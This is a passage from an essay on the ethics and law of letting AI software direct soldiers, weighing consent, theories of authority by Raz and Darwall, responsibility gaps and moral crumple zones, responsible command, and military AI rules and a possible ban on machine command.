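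If attitudes shifted that far, the expressive objection would lose most of its force, but the other two would not. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, complain that theorists often confuse the legitimacy of automated decisions with public acceptance of them. Soldiers might accept a machine officer even if the army had no right to appoint it.

### What soldiers agree to when they enlist

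Sparrow and Henschke's reply relies heavily on the claim that soldiers consent to serve larger purposes when they enlist. This claim does not apply to conscripts, who never consented to human command either. For volunteers, whether it holds depends on what they agreed to.

Enlisted recruits to the US armed forces swear to obey the President and "the officers appointed over me". This oath covers a plan that a program produces and an officer issues as her own order, but it doesn't cover orders from a program that holds command itself, unless the law makes the program an officer. But recruits also know they are agreeing to things they can't foresee. Someone who enlisted in 2005 did not specifically agree to work with ground robots, but could hardly say later that the army had broken its word by using them.

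Whether machine command is just another new piece of equipment depends on why soldiers would give a commander power over their lives in the first place. Skerker and colleagues have a theory about a related question, which is why soldiers on opposite sides may kill each other without wronging each other. They suggest that we can think of each soldier as giving up a right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war. Soldiers on both sides do this because each needs the same permission to protect their own country. (It is a model of what soldiers accept by taking on the role, not a claim that anyone says it aloud.)

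On this theory, soldiers give up the right only to beings that can bear duties, and bearing duties requires understanding the value of a human life. Skerker and colleagues think a machine cannot understand this, since it has no life to lose and no projects it cares about. An enemy officer also cannot pass his permission on to a machine. A client who lets an accountant see her finances has not allowed the accountant to send them to another firm, and an executive cannot hand a negotiation over to his seven-year-old daughter.

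One could argue likewise that a soldier lets a captain risk his life because she can grasp what she is risking, so she may not hand that power to a program. But the comparison with the accountant also allows some use of software. An accountant may put a client's figures into tax software without asking, as long as she still does the accounts. A captain does much the same when she uses software to compare routes and then chooses one, but if she forwards whatever it produces, she is in effect sending the work to another firm.

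An army could avoid the uncertainty by telling recruits that software may assign them dangerous tasks, and by offering soldiers who enlisted under the old terms a choice when they re-enlist. That would clarify what soldiers consent to, but not how freely they consent. In *Robots and Respect*, a reply to Sparrow's article of the same name, Jenkins and Purves (2016) cite an argument that armies "morally exploit" soldiers by handing moral responsibility to people in a vulnerable position. If a recruit signs because he has no other job, his signature is weak evidence that he finds machine command acceptable, though the same is true of human command.

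### Raz: authority as a service

Apart from how a machine would treat soldiers, another question is whether it could have the right to be obeyed at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes de facto authority, which people generally obey because many of them think it is legitimate, from normative authority, which is legitimate. A battlefield program could easily have de facto authority.

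The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the most influential account of the normative kind. He called it the service conception, because an authority earns its position by serving the people under it. Cyr (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, applied it to AI in government and set out its three parts:

- **Normal justification.** An authority is legitimate over someone who would comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by accepting its directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons herself.
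- **Dependence.** The authority should base its directives on those same reasons.
- **Pre-emption.** Its directive replaces her own weighing of the reasons, and does not just count as one more of them.

In the previous section's example, software found a platoon a safer route across open ground than its officer did. The soldiers have reason to cross and to stay alive. If the software regularly finds safer routes, they comply better with those reasons by following it. The normal justification test does not require an authority to be human, so a better-informed machine could pass it.

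But it would pass only for some decisions and some people. Soldiers also have reason not to kill civilians, so software that is excellent at choosing routes but poor at recognising civilians would have authority only over routes. A scout who grew up in the valley might know the ground better than the software, in which case she would not have to obey it there unless the others depended on her keeping to the plan. Software built to take the objective regardless of the harm would fail the dependence test, since it would ignore one of the soldiers' main reasons. By contrast, a captain's authority covers nearly everything a private does on duty, including things the private does better.

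Pre-emption is harder to justify. In the earlier headset example, a soldier who always lets the machine's label replace her judgement gets 950 out of 1,000 people right. Suppose that 20 of the machine's 50 mistakes are glaring enough for her to catch, and that she also mistakes five correct labels for errors. If she overrules the machine in those 25 cases, she gets 965 right. *Against Deference to Authority* makes this kind of objection to Raz's account of the state. A habit of automatic obedience that can give way in some cases will probably lead to better results than setting one's own reasons aside entirely. Since Raz justifies authority by its results, his own argument seems to favour the habit.

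Raz adds that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Placani (2021), who criticises this condition, takes it to mean that they must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether the authority qualifies. For soldiers, this would mean access to the software's record, including its failures. An army that kept the record secret could not expect soldiers to treat the software as legitimate on Raz's terms, however good the record was.

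It is also unclear whether following a machine counts as obedience. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, describes the problem as how one can justify "subjecting one's will to that of another", and a program may have no will. Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority*, points out that when people do what a doctor advises, they let the doctor decide, but there is "neither command nor obedience". The software's better information may prove only that soldiers should trust its advice. That would still give it a great deal of effective authority, but it wouldn't explain why an army may punish a soldier who ignores it.

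### Darwall: authority between persons

Stephen Darwall thinks that the service conception leaves out the right to command. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, he argues that Raz's test supplies "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. A retired colonel who lives near the base might plan patrols better than anyone in it. The soldiers would do better to follow his plans and would be foolish to ignore him, but he has no right to give them orders, and they would not wrong him by ignoring him.

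Darwall holds that real authority involves accountability. His book *The Second-Person Standpoint* uses the example of a sergeant who orders a private to do push-ups. If the order is valid, a private who refuses in some sense wrongs the sergeant, to whom he is accountable, rather than merely making a mistake. His reason to obey comes from the relationship between them, not from any good that the push-ups will do.

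Applied to machines, the argument runs:

1. To command is to make a demand that others are accountable to you for meeting.
2. Only someone who can hold others to account, and whom they can hold to account in return, has the standing to make such demands.
3. A machine can do neither.
4. Therefore a machine cannot command anyone, however good its directions are.

This conclusion is stranger than those of the other objections because it implies that machine command is impossible rather than wrong. On this view, software could direct every soldier in an army without commanding them, because they would not be accountable to it.

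A simple answer is for a general to order a brigade to follow a program's assignments until noon. A soldier who refused an assignment would be disobeying the general, so the program would need no standing of its own. Similarly, drivers have a duty to stop at a red light, but a driver who runs it wrongs other people, not the light. Darwall's view allows this arrangement as long as the general is truly answerable, so soldiers must be able to challenge the general's decision to rely on the program. It does not allow a program to make demands for which no person is answerable.

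*Robot warfare* (Madock, 2024) describes a paradox about autonomous weapons that bears on whether a future machine could itself have standing. A weapon that people could properly hold responsible would need human-level moral reasoning, and anything with that would deserve the same consideration as a human soldier. Sending it into battle would then be no better than sending a person, so the army would have no reason to build it. The paradox is much weaker for command software, because armies want it for its speed and knowledge, which would still be useful if the software deserved moral consideration. The army would then have obligations to the software, as it now has to human commanders.

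Philosophers have not settled the dispute between Raz and Darwall. Star and Delmas (2011) side with Raz on what they consider Darwall's strongest criticism, then propose another conception of practical authority that they think is a better starting point than either. An army needs to explain both why a soldier should follow instructions from good software and why somebody may hold her to account if she doesn't. Raz's account may explain the first and Darwall's the second.

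### Four cases

Each night, a platoon has to keep one soldier at an exposed post that enemy drones often attack. The arguments lead to different conclusions depending on how the platoon chooses who goes.

**A fair lottery.** A sergeant might draw a name from a helmet to decide which soldier faces death. A random draw cannot respect anyone, give reasons or answer for the result, yet few people would say that the soldier drawn has a complaint. Many would prefer the draw to the sergeant's choice because it treats the soldiers as equals. The Kantian objection must therefore be wrong if it means that a person has to choose who faces death. Republican theorists and Darwall can both accept the lottery, since the soldiers can question the sergeant's decision to hold it.

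When a soldier is chosen by lot for a dangerous task, it makes no difference if a computer draws the name, but it does matter if the computer picks the soldier whose death would hurt the platoon least. That ranks soldiers by their usefulness, and the one it picks may well feel used. He would have the same complaint if the sergeant ranked them that way, so some of what disturbs people about machine command may be the ranking.

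**A hidden machine.** A program writes the order to take the post and sends it over the signature of the captain, who never saw it. Nearly every argument counts against this. The soldier cannot consent to an arrangement she doesn't know about, or challenge the program's power over her. The program might give excellent orders and still fail Raz's requirement that she be able to know that it is legitimate. On Darwall's account, she thinks she is answering to her captain, who has asked nothing of her.

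When soldiers don't know that a machine is giving their orders, only the expressive objection is unclear, because the arrangement can't insult them while they are unaware of it, though it may once they find out. But most of the wrong in such a case is the deception, and an order that a clerk had forged in the captain's name would be about as bad. Armies can avoid the deception by marking each order with its origin, which takes very little effort.

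Suppose a lieutenant reads aloud a soldier's name that a program has displayed on her tablet. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* argues that it is wrong to let "a mere means" decide how to treat persons, but that people who act on a decision support system's output maintain respect for those the decisions affect. On that view, the lieutenant's presence is enough to maintain respect for the soldier. Skerker and colleagues emphasize the capacity to weigh a life, which seems to lead to the same conclusion, because the lieutenant has that capacity even if she doesn't use it.

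I find this hard to accept if she never refuses a name. Without her, the program would send the same soldiers to the post, and the same number would die. Her presence matters if she knows something about the soldiers that the program doesn't, has time to think, and can refuse without penalty. Darwall's account is the easiest to satisfy, because she has standing and the soldiers can hold her to account for the order. On Raz's account, it makes no difference who reads out the order. If she only reads out what the program decides, the expressive objection may even get stronger, since the army is now treating two people as parts of a machine.

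Suppose that platoons under human command lose eight of every 100 soldiers on each tour, and platoons under software command lose five. The army publishes the figures, and a group of soldiers volunteers to serve under software command.

A possible objection comes from Sparrow's 2016 article, which responds to writers who defended American drone strikes in Pakistan on the ground that local civilians preferred them to attacks by the Pakistani army. Sparrow argues that a choice between two threats is close to coercion, and that the civilians' preference for the less deadly one does not justify imposing it on them. The volunteers are in a better position because they joined an army knowing that someone would send them into danger, while nobody had a right to endanger the civilians at all. The volunteers' consent would be suspect only if the army had made human command worse than it needed to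 be, or if they were in fact conscripts choosing between two dangers that others had imposed on them.

This case is the hardest for the expressive objection, because forbidding the software would lead to three more deaths in every 100 to protect the volunteers from an insult they don't feel. Kantians and republicans have a stronger objection, since both traditions hold that some agreements are invalid even if people enter them freely, such as a contract to become a slave. The volunteers should at least be able to return to human command after the tour. Their vote also doesn't bind soldiers who join the platoon later or civilians in its path, and the platoon's survival figures are no reassurance to those civilians.

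### The debate over robots and respect

Sparrow and Henschke find it difficult to see how it could be permissible to let machines kill people if it is wrong to let machines tell people what to do. Armies that rely on autonomous weapons may therefore have to choose between accepting machine command and giving up those weapons.

Philosophers had already argued for years about whether machines may kill. In his 2016 article, Sparrow accepted that autonomous weapons could become reliable in places with few civilians, such as under the sea, but he objected to them even there. He drew on Thomas Nagel's "War and Massacre" (1972), which holds that hostile acts must address the enemy as a person and not merely deal with a situation. Sparrow argued that when a weapon chooses its target, in a sense nobody decides whether that person should live or die.

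Sparrow admitted a weakness in this argument. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away doesn't know whom it will kill, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. If that officer can still respect the enemy, perhaps an officer who launches an autonomous weapon can too. Sparrow therefore relied instead on convention. A survey had found strong hostility to robots that kill, and he took this to mean that most people think killing by robot treats human beings "like vermin". He thought this was enough to support a treaty banning such weapons, but conceded that the case was weaker than many critics would like.

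Jenkins and Purves replied that the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is an illusion. They added that if an army could expect autonomous weapons to kill fewer civilians than its soldiers would, using them would fit an intuitive understanding of respect. In his rejoinder, *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), Sparrow defended the idea that some weapons are evil in themselves. He argued that this cannot just mean that they are indiscriminate, because an army can fence off and mark a minefield, or just that they cause great suffering, because accepted weapons do too. Skerker and colleagues, who include Jenkins and Purves, were still unconvinced in their later article. They wrote that poison gas and napalm are cruel to their victims, while an autonomous weapon might kill with an ordinary missile. Yet they thought Sparrow had noticed a real wrong, and they offered their theory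 about the rights that soldiers give up as a better explanation.

Others reject the whole approach. Madock imagines a war in which all the soldiers stay at home and robots fight in an empty zone, under rules that both countries have agreed. Such a war must be permissible, since nobody dies, but Madock says the respect objection would still forbid it because the robots cannot respect their opponents. Sparrow, however, was objecting to the killing of people, and where the only targets are robots there is nobody to disrespect, so the example does not refute Sparrow. It works better as a reminder that death and suffering are most of what is wrong with war. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, defend autonomous weapons by appealing to the rights that just war theory assumes, which shows that one need not be a consequentialist to defend them.

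Kevin Jon Heller is openly consequentialist. In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, he complains that critics assume a human decision to kill would make war less violent, and asks them to explain why. If a weapon's unpredictable errors kill fewer civilians than soldiers' predictable ones, he sees no moral argument against the weapon. He also considers teams of soldiers and machines, where Marta Bo, one of the critics he answers, worries that decision-support software can "hamper" soldiers' autonomy by shaping their choices. Heller replies that "enable" would be a better word if the software helps soldiers find lawful targets more accurately, and that only evidence can show which word fits.

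His challenge is a good one for anyone who thinks human command is kinder. His only answer to people who think soldiers should have a say even if the results are worse is that more lives would be lost. He is half right about autonomy. Accurate software helps a soldier spare civilians if she wants to, but if she simply follows it every time, she makes fewer decisions herself, even though she spares more civilians.

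### Whether a ban on commanding implies a ban on killing

Sparrow and Henschke's warning seems plausible because killing people is worse than telling them what to do, but permission to kill does not always include permission to command. Someone may kill an attacker in self-defence, yet has no right to order a passer-by to stand in the way. In war, an army may attack enemy soldiers but not its own.

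The warning therefore holds for only some objections to machine command, and it holds best for the expressive objection. If taking orders from a machine is an insult, being hunted by one is surely a greater one. The warning also holds for the Kantian objection, if Nagel is right that even killing must show respect for the enemy as a person. It fails for Darwall's objection, because firing a missile at people makes no demand of them and so requires no standing. It also largely fails for the republican objection, which mostly concerns power over people who live under it, because enemy soldiers were never entitled to a say in each other's plans.

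On Skerker and colleagues' theory, autonomous killing could even be harder to justify than command by software. An army can ask its own soldiers whether they accept software as a commander, but it cannot get the enemy's agreement to be killed by software, and they think soldiers could not waive their right against being killed by a machine anyway. A country could then ban autonomous killing and still let software command volunteers. A country that relied on Darwall instead could allow a ship's automatic guns to fire on attacking aircraft but refuse to let software give the crew orders of its own.

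In many real teams, the machine would direct people in order to kill other people. Sparrow has since extended the question of respect from single weapons to autonomous military operations, in *Robots and Respect Revisited*. When a program picks a target and sends the coordinates to a howitzer crew, a human still fires the gun. But Skerker and colleagues object to machines that *target* people, and here the program does the targeting. The crew members could weigh the value of a human life, but they have only a set of coordinates, so if the objection to autonomous weapons is sound, having a human fire the gun does not answer it.

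## Responsibility and law when machines direct soldiers

Suppose a program sends a squad across a bridge, the enemy is waiting on the far side, and four soldiers die. If a lieutenant had chosen the bridge, the soldiers' parents could at least have asked her why. Sparrow and Henschke expect the parents of soldiers killed under a machine's direction to ask whom they should blame. They suspect that the law will eventually assign responsibility to a person further up the chain of command, even if morality does not.

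### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. People usually blame someone only for what that person could foresee and control, but a machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its makers nor its operators could foresee. Matthias argued that blaming them would be unfair, yet nobody can sensibly blame the machine either.

Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in a 2007 article, "Killer Robots". The argument, which Schieman, in *The Soldier’s Share*, sets out in order to reject it, runs roughly as follows:

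1. An army fights justly only if someone bears responsibility for each wrongful killing.
2. The engineers do not bear it if the weapon made a choice they could not predict.
3. The commander who launched the weapon does not bear it either, for the same reason.
4. The weapon cannot bear it, because it is not the kind of thing that anyone can justly hold to account.
5. Therefore no army may use such weapons.

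The argument changes when the dead are the army's own soldiers. The first premise is about wrongful killing, but the enemy who shot the soldiers on the bridge was probably entitled to do so. Their own side may have done wrong by exposing them to a needless or badly judged risk. Soldiers also die under excellent orders, so four deaths do not prove that anyone made a mistake. But an army owes its own soldiers more than it owes the enemy, because it trained them to obey and then sent them into danger. Their families have a claim to an explanation even if nobody is to blame.

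In most cases the explanation would be something a person did or failed to do. Someone may have failed to update a map, similar to the outdated record behind the school strike in Minab. A general may have set the program to put speed ahead of avoiding losses, or the supplier may have skipped its tests. There is a gap in responsibility only if everyone took reasonable care and the program still chose the bridge for reasons nobody could have foreseen.

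Even then, a commander can foresee mistakes in general without foreseeing a particular one. If tests show that one assignment in 1,000 is a serious mistake, and a brigade's program issues 200 assignments a day, she should expect about six serious mistakes a month. She is responsible for accepting those six. If human planners would have made ten, she can defend her decision to use the program. The parents may then have nobody to blame for the bridge, but she must still answer for that decision.

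### Moving responsibility up the chain

The philosopher Nathan Wood thinks that people who debate "autonomous" weapons overlook the people responsible for using them. Wood (2024) holds that in almost all cases one or more people will be "ultimately and obviously responsible" for deploying the weapon and for everything that follows.

Schieman adds that war is a collective activity, so responsibility for killing has never belonged to one person alone. Soldiers kill for a political community, under commanders who share the responsibility. One of his examples is Steven Green, an American soldier who murdered an Iraqi family after telling his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Green was to blame, but so were the superiors who left an obviously unfit man on duty. A commander who deploys an unfit machine is to blame in a similar way, even though nobody can blame the machine.

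Commanders can also limit the mistakes a machine can make. The US Navy's Captor, which entered service in the late 1970s, was a mine that released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a Soviet submarine. It could not detect whether there was a war on, so the Navy controlled where and when to lay it. Schieman concedes that this puts a heavy burden on commanders, who may be to blame for mere incompetence, but he does not think unfairness is a reason to reject the view.

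Schieman's reply works better for weapons than for machines that give orders. The "soldier's share" in his title is the part of the killing that an autonomous weapon takes over from a soldier, which leaves a human commander above it. Software that directs soldiers takes over the commander's share. Schieman considers General Curtis LeMay, who had Japanese cities burned in the Second World War, far more culpable than the bombardiers, and he notes that soldiers are often in no position to weigh the costs of a campaign. If a program had chosen the cities, the bombardiers would have been no better placed to weigh those costs, and responsibility would have had to move to whoever installed the program and set its goals.

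The more senior the person held responsible, the less that person knows about the particular decision. A defence minister who approved the software for the whole army should answer for it, but she probably could not tell the parents anything about the bridge.

### People as handlers

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, places responsibility closer to the event. He proposes that people who work with opaque AI should see themselves as its "handlers", like the handlers of military dogs, rather than its users. Nobody fully understands why a dog acts as it does, but a handler who has trained with it can often sense when it is about to misbehave. If he takes off the muzzle and the dog bites the wrong person, he is responsible.

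Handlers of AI would take part in its training and deliberately try to trick or break it. In the field, an officer could order them to use the system, but they would have to refuse if that would be unlawful. After a mistake, they would help technicians find out what had gone wrong. The role would give the victims' families a named person who had a real chance to prevent the mistake.

However, Wood assumes that the handlers are "in charge" and "call the shots". If software directs the squad to a particular bridge, the squad is not handling the software in that sense. A guide dog is a closer comparison than a combat dog. Its owner chooses the route and decides when to cross the road, but the dog steers her around obstacles and refuses to go forward if a car is coming. She follows its lead because it can see what she can't, and soldiers might follow route-planning software for the same reason.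 But unlike the owner, who can let go of the harness whenever she likes, the soldiers may be under orders to keep following.

The model fits better if the handler is an officer at headquarters who has trained with the program, watches its assignments and can suspend it. She would then answer to the soldiers it directs. She would need unusual powers for her rank, since a captain might have to stop a program in the middle of a colonel's attack. She would also need enough time for each assignment. With 200 assignments in a 12-hour shift, she would have 3.6 minutes for each, but with 2,000 she would have only 22 seconds. Wood acknowledges that a networked AI, unlike a dog, can spread one failure across many machines. A faulty update could misdirect every platoon in the brigade before the handler noticed a pattern.

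### The moral crumple zone

The person named as responsible may not be the right one. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which blame for an automated system's actions falls on the nearest human, who had little control over them. That person protects the system and its makers by absorbing the blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

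One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic and left a confusing situation to pilots who had little practice in flying by hand at that altitude. A less clear-cut case came in 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, while the safety driver, who had not been watching the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was partly at fault, but the company had given her the tedious job of watching a car that seldom required her to intervene.

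Armies can create a crumple zone by giving someone formal authority without effective authority. A battery officer with ten seconds to veto a fire mission could easily be left with the blame for it. So could a "handler" if the army adopts Wood's title without the training and the power to refuse. Soldiers who die could also be blamed, because they can't explain why they were logged 40 metres off the recommended route.

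In a fair inquiry, investigators would ask what the officer could have known, how long she had, and whether she could have refused without penalty. If no careful person could have found the mistake in ten seconds, they should examine the conduct of whoever decided ten seconds was enough.

### Responsible command

The law of war has long required armed forces to be under responsible command. Article 1 of the Hague Regulations of 1907 grants the rights of belligerents to militias only if, among other conditions, they are "commanded by a person responsible for his subordinates". Article 43 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines a party's armed forces as those "under a command responsible to that Party for the conduct of its subordinates". The United States has not ratified the protocol, but, as Schieman notes, its law of war manual also makes responsible command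 a condition of combatant privileges. These include immunity from prosecution for lawful acts of war, so soldiers have a personal interest in who commands them.

A machine alone could not meet the requirement. The Hague text requires "a person", and although the protocol refers only to "a command", that command must be responsible, and the law has no way to hold a machine responsible. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the group of government experts negotiating on autonomous weapons, says that the law of war imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not on machines".

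But none of these texts requires a person at every level of command. A platoon that takes its assignments from software can still belong to a force under responsible command if a human officer above the platoon is responsible for what it does.

Article 87 of the protocol makes it harder to replace officers with software. It obliges states to require commanders to prevent, suppress and report breaches of the law, and to make sure their subordinates know their duties. In a brigade of 4,000 soldiers, more than 100 officers might share that work. If software replaced everyone between the brigade's commander and the troops, the commander would still have these duties but could not realistically fulfil them. The law therefore limits how many layers of human command an army can remove, although it does not specify a number.

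Commanders can also be guilty of their subordinates' crimes. After the Second World War, the United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for failing to prevent atrocities by his troops. Schieman reads the case as making commanders liable for crimes they should have known about. Under Protocol I, superiors are responsible for a subordinate's breach if they had information that should have led them to conclude it was about to happen and did not take all feasible measures to prevent it. Warnings in a program's log could count as such information.

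All these rules hold commanders responsible for what their soldiers do to other people, but none holds anyone responsible for sending a squad across the wrong bridge. The parents of soldiers killed there would have to rely on national law. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the US Supreme Court barred claims against the federal government for injuries that arise from military service. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a suit by the father of a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned, the Court also protected manufacturers from liability if they follow reasonably precise specifications approved by the government and warn it of dangers they know about. That protection may be weaker for software that learns, since nobody specifies precisely what it will do.

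Families in Britain have had more success. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court let relatives of soldiers killed in Iraq pursue claims about equipment and training, but warned judges against second-guessing decisions made in battle. Courts could treat a claim about software either way, because the program is bought as equipment but used to choose the bridge in battle.

### Orders and refusals

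Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, soldiers who commit crimes under orders remain responsible unless they were legally obliged to obey, they did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. This defence applies only to orders from a government or a superior.

A program is neither a government nor a superior, so a gunner who shells a hospital because a screen gave her its coordinates might be unable to plead superior orders, unless an officer had ordered her to follow the program. Her more natural defence would be that she thought the coordinates were those of a barracks. Neither defence would help if the screen showed her that the target was a hospital full of patients.

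Article 33 removes an excuse but does not itself require soldiers to refuse orders. The duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders comes from customary law and national military law. This duty applies whether the instruction comes from an officer or a program, since no instruction can make an obvious crime lawful.

The law is less clear about a soldier who refuses to cross the bridge because she thinks the program has made a mistake. The crossing is dangerous but lawful. American military law punishes people who disobey superior officers, and Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice also covers lawful orders from other members of the armed forces. A program is not a member of the armed forces, so ignoring it is not in itself disobedience.

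But under the American Manual for Courts-Martial, the form of an order and the method of transmitting it do not matter. If a captain approves the crossing and the program displays it, the soldier has received the captain's order, and the army can punish her if she refuses.

Suppose instead that the captain has told the squad to follow all of the program's instructions until noon. Under the manual, the offence of disobeying a superior officer requires a specific mandate to do or not to do a specific act. The soldier's lawyer could argue that the captain's order was too vague. The prosecution could reply that the program's assignment made it specific, or charge her with breaking a regulation or neglecting her duty. The prosecution would probably succeed if a clear regulation required soldiers to follow the program. Her offence would still be against the people who made the regulation, which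 fits the view that a machine has no standing to command.

An army could make this fairer by letting soldiers ask an officer to confirm an instruction, and punishing a refusal only after the officer has done so. Confirmation might take a minute at the bridge, but a ship's crew facing a missile would not have that long.

### Rules on military AI

Most rules on military AI concern the use of force, so they cover soldiers' deaths only in certain cases.

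| Rule | Main subject | Software picks a target for a human gun crew | Software sends a squad across a bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Weapon systems | Covered if the software counts as part of a weapon system | Not covered |
| Britain's JSP 936 (2024) | All AI in defence | Covered | Covered by general principles |
| Elements agreed by government experts (September 2026) | Lethal autonomous weapons | Probably not covered while people fire the gun | Not covered |

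The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) governs autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons. It requires that people be able to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. Commanders and operators must also use such weapons with appropriate care and in line with the law of war (Garamone, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023).

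The directive protects soldiers from their own side's weapons. Its original 2012 version, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted, defined an "unintended engagement" as force that damages people or objects "that human operators did not intend to be the targets". That definition covers an American soldier whom an American drone shoots by mistake, but not one whom a program sends into enemy fire.

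In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in late July. Senator Ruben Gallego warned in a letter that a hurried revision could endanger American troops, and mentioned shorter testing and less room for human judgement (Gallego, 2026). According to his office's summary of the letter, he asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire, but not whether software may order soldiers into danger. The memorandum also requires a yearly review, CSIS reports, so the Pentagon will have regular opportunities to add a rule on such orders.

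Britain's JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, covers more than weapons. It builds on the ministry's ethical principles, which require clear human responsibility for AI systems and an assessment of their effects on people, including the ministry's own personnel. A program that sends soldiers across bridges would have to meet both requirements. But the principles do not specify whether the program may give orders, or whether a soldier may refuse them.

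An international group of government experts adopted a set of elements for rules on autonomous weapons on 4 September 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes their definition, which covers combinations of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". This definition does not seem to cover a howitzer that people load and fire.

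The definition may still cover some of the software. It applies to components "operating together", and EJIL: Talk! warns that parts of a network could fall under it merely because they can contribute to an autonomous attack. If the program that directs the howitzer crew also controls armed drones that attack by themselves, it might count as part of an autonomous weapon. The rules would then govern the program's role in the drones' attacks, but not its instructions to the crew.

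The draft of December 2025 asks states to operate autonomous weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control". Read strictly, this would keep software out of the chain of command above such weapons. *Box V* (2026), a statement to the experts by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, shows that similar wording was still in the text in March. But the final version may differ from the draft. Austria complained in September that a few delegations had demanded fundamental last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had been removed, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

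On 21 November, countries agreed to work on a possible accord by 2028, but did not promise to make it binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) adds that the talks proceed by consensus, so any country can block a deal. The negotiators could include machines that direct a state's own troops, but they have struggled for years to agree on the narrower subject of weapons.

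### A ban on machine command

Sparrow and Henschke say that if societies reject machine command, states will have to consider whether to prohibit minotaur teams, either in war generally or in certain roles. The effect of a prohibition would depend heavily on its wording, which they do not propose.

A ban on giving software formal command would be easy to accept because it would change little. Software could still give advice, and people could still follow it. A ban on giving software effective authority would address the real concern, but officers could break it without noticing as they came to rely on a good program. It would also forbid software from running an ammunition depot, which few people object to.

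A narrower rule might forbid an army from sending soldiers into serious danger on a program's instruction unless a named officer with enough time and information to refuse had approved it. This would affect patrols and gun crews more than depot staff. It would need an exception for emergencies such as an incoming missile, when waiting for approval could kill the people the rule is meant to protect.

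Other countries would find it very hard to verify any of these bans. An inspector can count missile launchers, but can't tell by looking at a tablet whether a captain or a program chose the assignment on it, so inspectors would need the records. If a program had directed soldiers without approval in 1% of cases, a random sample of 300 genuine records would have a 95% chance of including at least one such case. But an army that was cheating could add false approvals, and even an honest army would not want to show a rival how it plans attacks. An army could also comply in peacetime and remove the approval step on the first day of a war.

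States obey some rules of war that nobody can fully verify. For example, they often treat prisoners well, partly so that the enemy will do the same. A ban on machine command lacks that incentive because it protects each army's own soldiers whether or not the enemy complies. An army that cheats may also be able to act faster.

A national rule is therefore more practical than a treaty, although a country that adopted such a rule would risk facing faster opponents. The country's own auditors could read the genuine records and check how long officers took over each approval and how often they refused. The GGE on LAWS draft would have states investigate incidents in which autonomous weapons may have broken the law of war. An army could extend such investigations to deaths among its own soldiers while a program was directing them. The parents of the squad at the bridge could then learn who had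 approved the crossing, whether anyone could have stopped it, and what information the program had about the far bank.

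## How officers, cadets and scholars have responded

The minotaur was meant to challenge Scharre's centaur, and Scharre conceded a good deal when he and Sparrow discussed it for half an hour on an Army War College podcast in June 2023. He called the minotaur "a really compelling image", though also "kind of creepy". He agreed that AI had proved better at office work than at moving through the physical world, although a few years earlier many people had expected it to put truck drivers out of work first. He also accepted that nobody could say how far AI would progress.

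But Scharre did not accept that it settles who will be in charge. His example was facial recognition, which China and the United States use very differently because their laws and publics differ. He thinks societies can also choose which military decisions to leave to machines. The comparison is loose, because a country that restricts facial recognition does not risk losing a war over it. Scharre himself acknowledged this when he said that a country that neglects its defence could cease to exist. Sparrow likewise argued that if an enemy hands command to AI and starts winning, a government will find it hard to refuse to do the same on the ground that taking orders from machines is dehumanising.

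Scharre also observed that armed forces adopt technology slowly, especially when it threatens how they see themselves. Cavalry officers resisted the tank. Sailors resisted steam because they saw their job as climbing masts and working the rigging, not turning wrenches in an engine room. In 2023 AI received only about 1% of the US defense budget, although a former defense secretary had called it his top priority. Scharre expected officers to welcome fast, precise machines but to hesitate over machines that make moves nobody understands, as chess and Go programs sometimes do.

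That gives societies time to choose, but navies did eventually adopt steam. Office software has also spread much faster than Scharre's examples suggest. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI service, reached 1.5 million users in six months. Sparrow suspected that people in the military were already using ChatGPT for routine letters, some of them important, and predicted that such tools would spread through the bureaucracy even if it banned them.

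Sparrow thinks the centaur is popular partly because officers find it flattering: they keep the work they love, and robots do the grunt work. A company that told generals its machine was better at their jobs than they were would have "a pretty short conversation", so companies promise to take over the routine work instead. This is a reason to discount officers' enthusiasm for the centaur, though it doesn't show that the centaur is a bad forecast. Sparrow recommended also asking people lower in the hierarchy what working with these systems is like.

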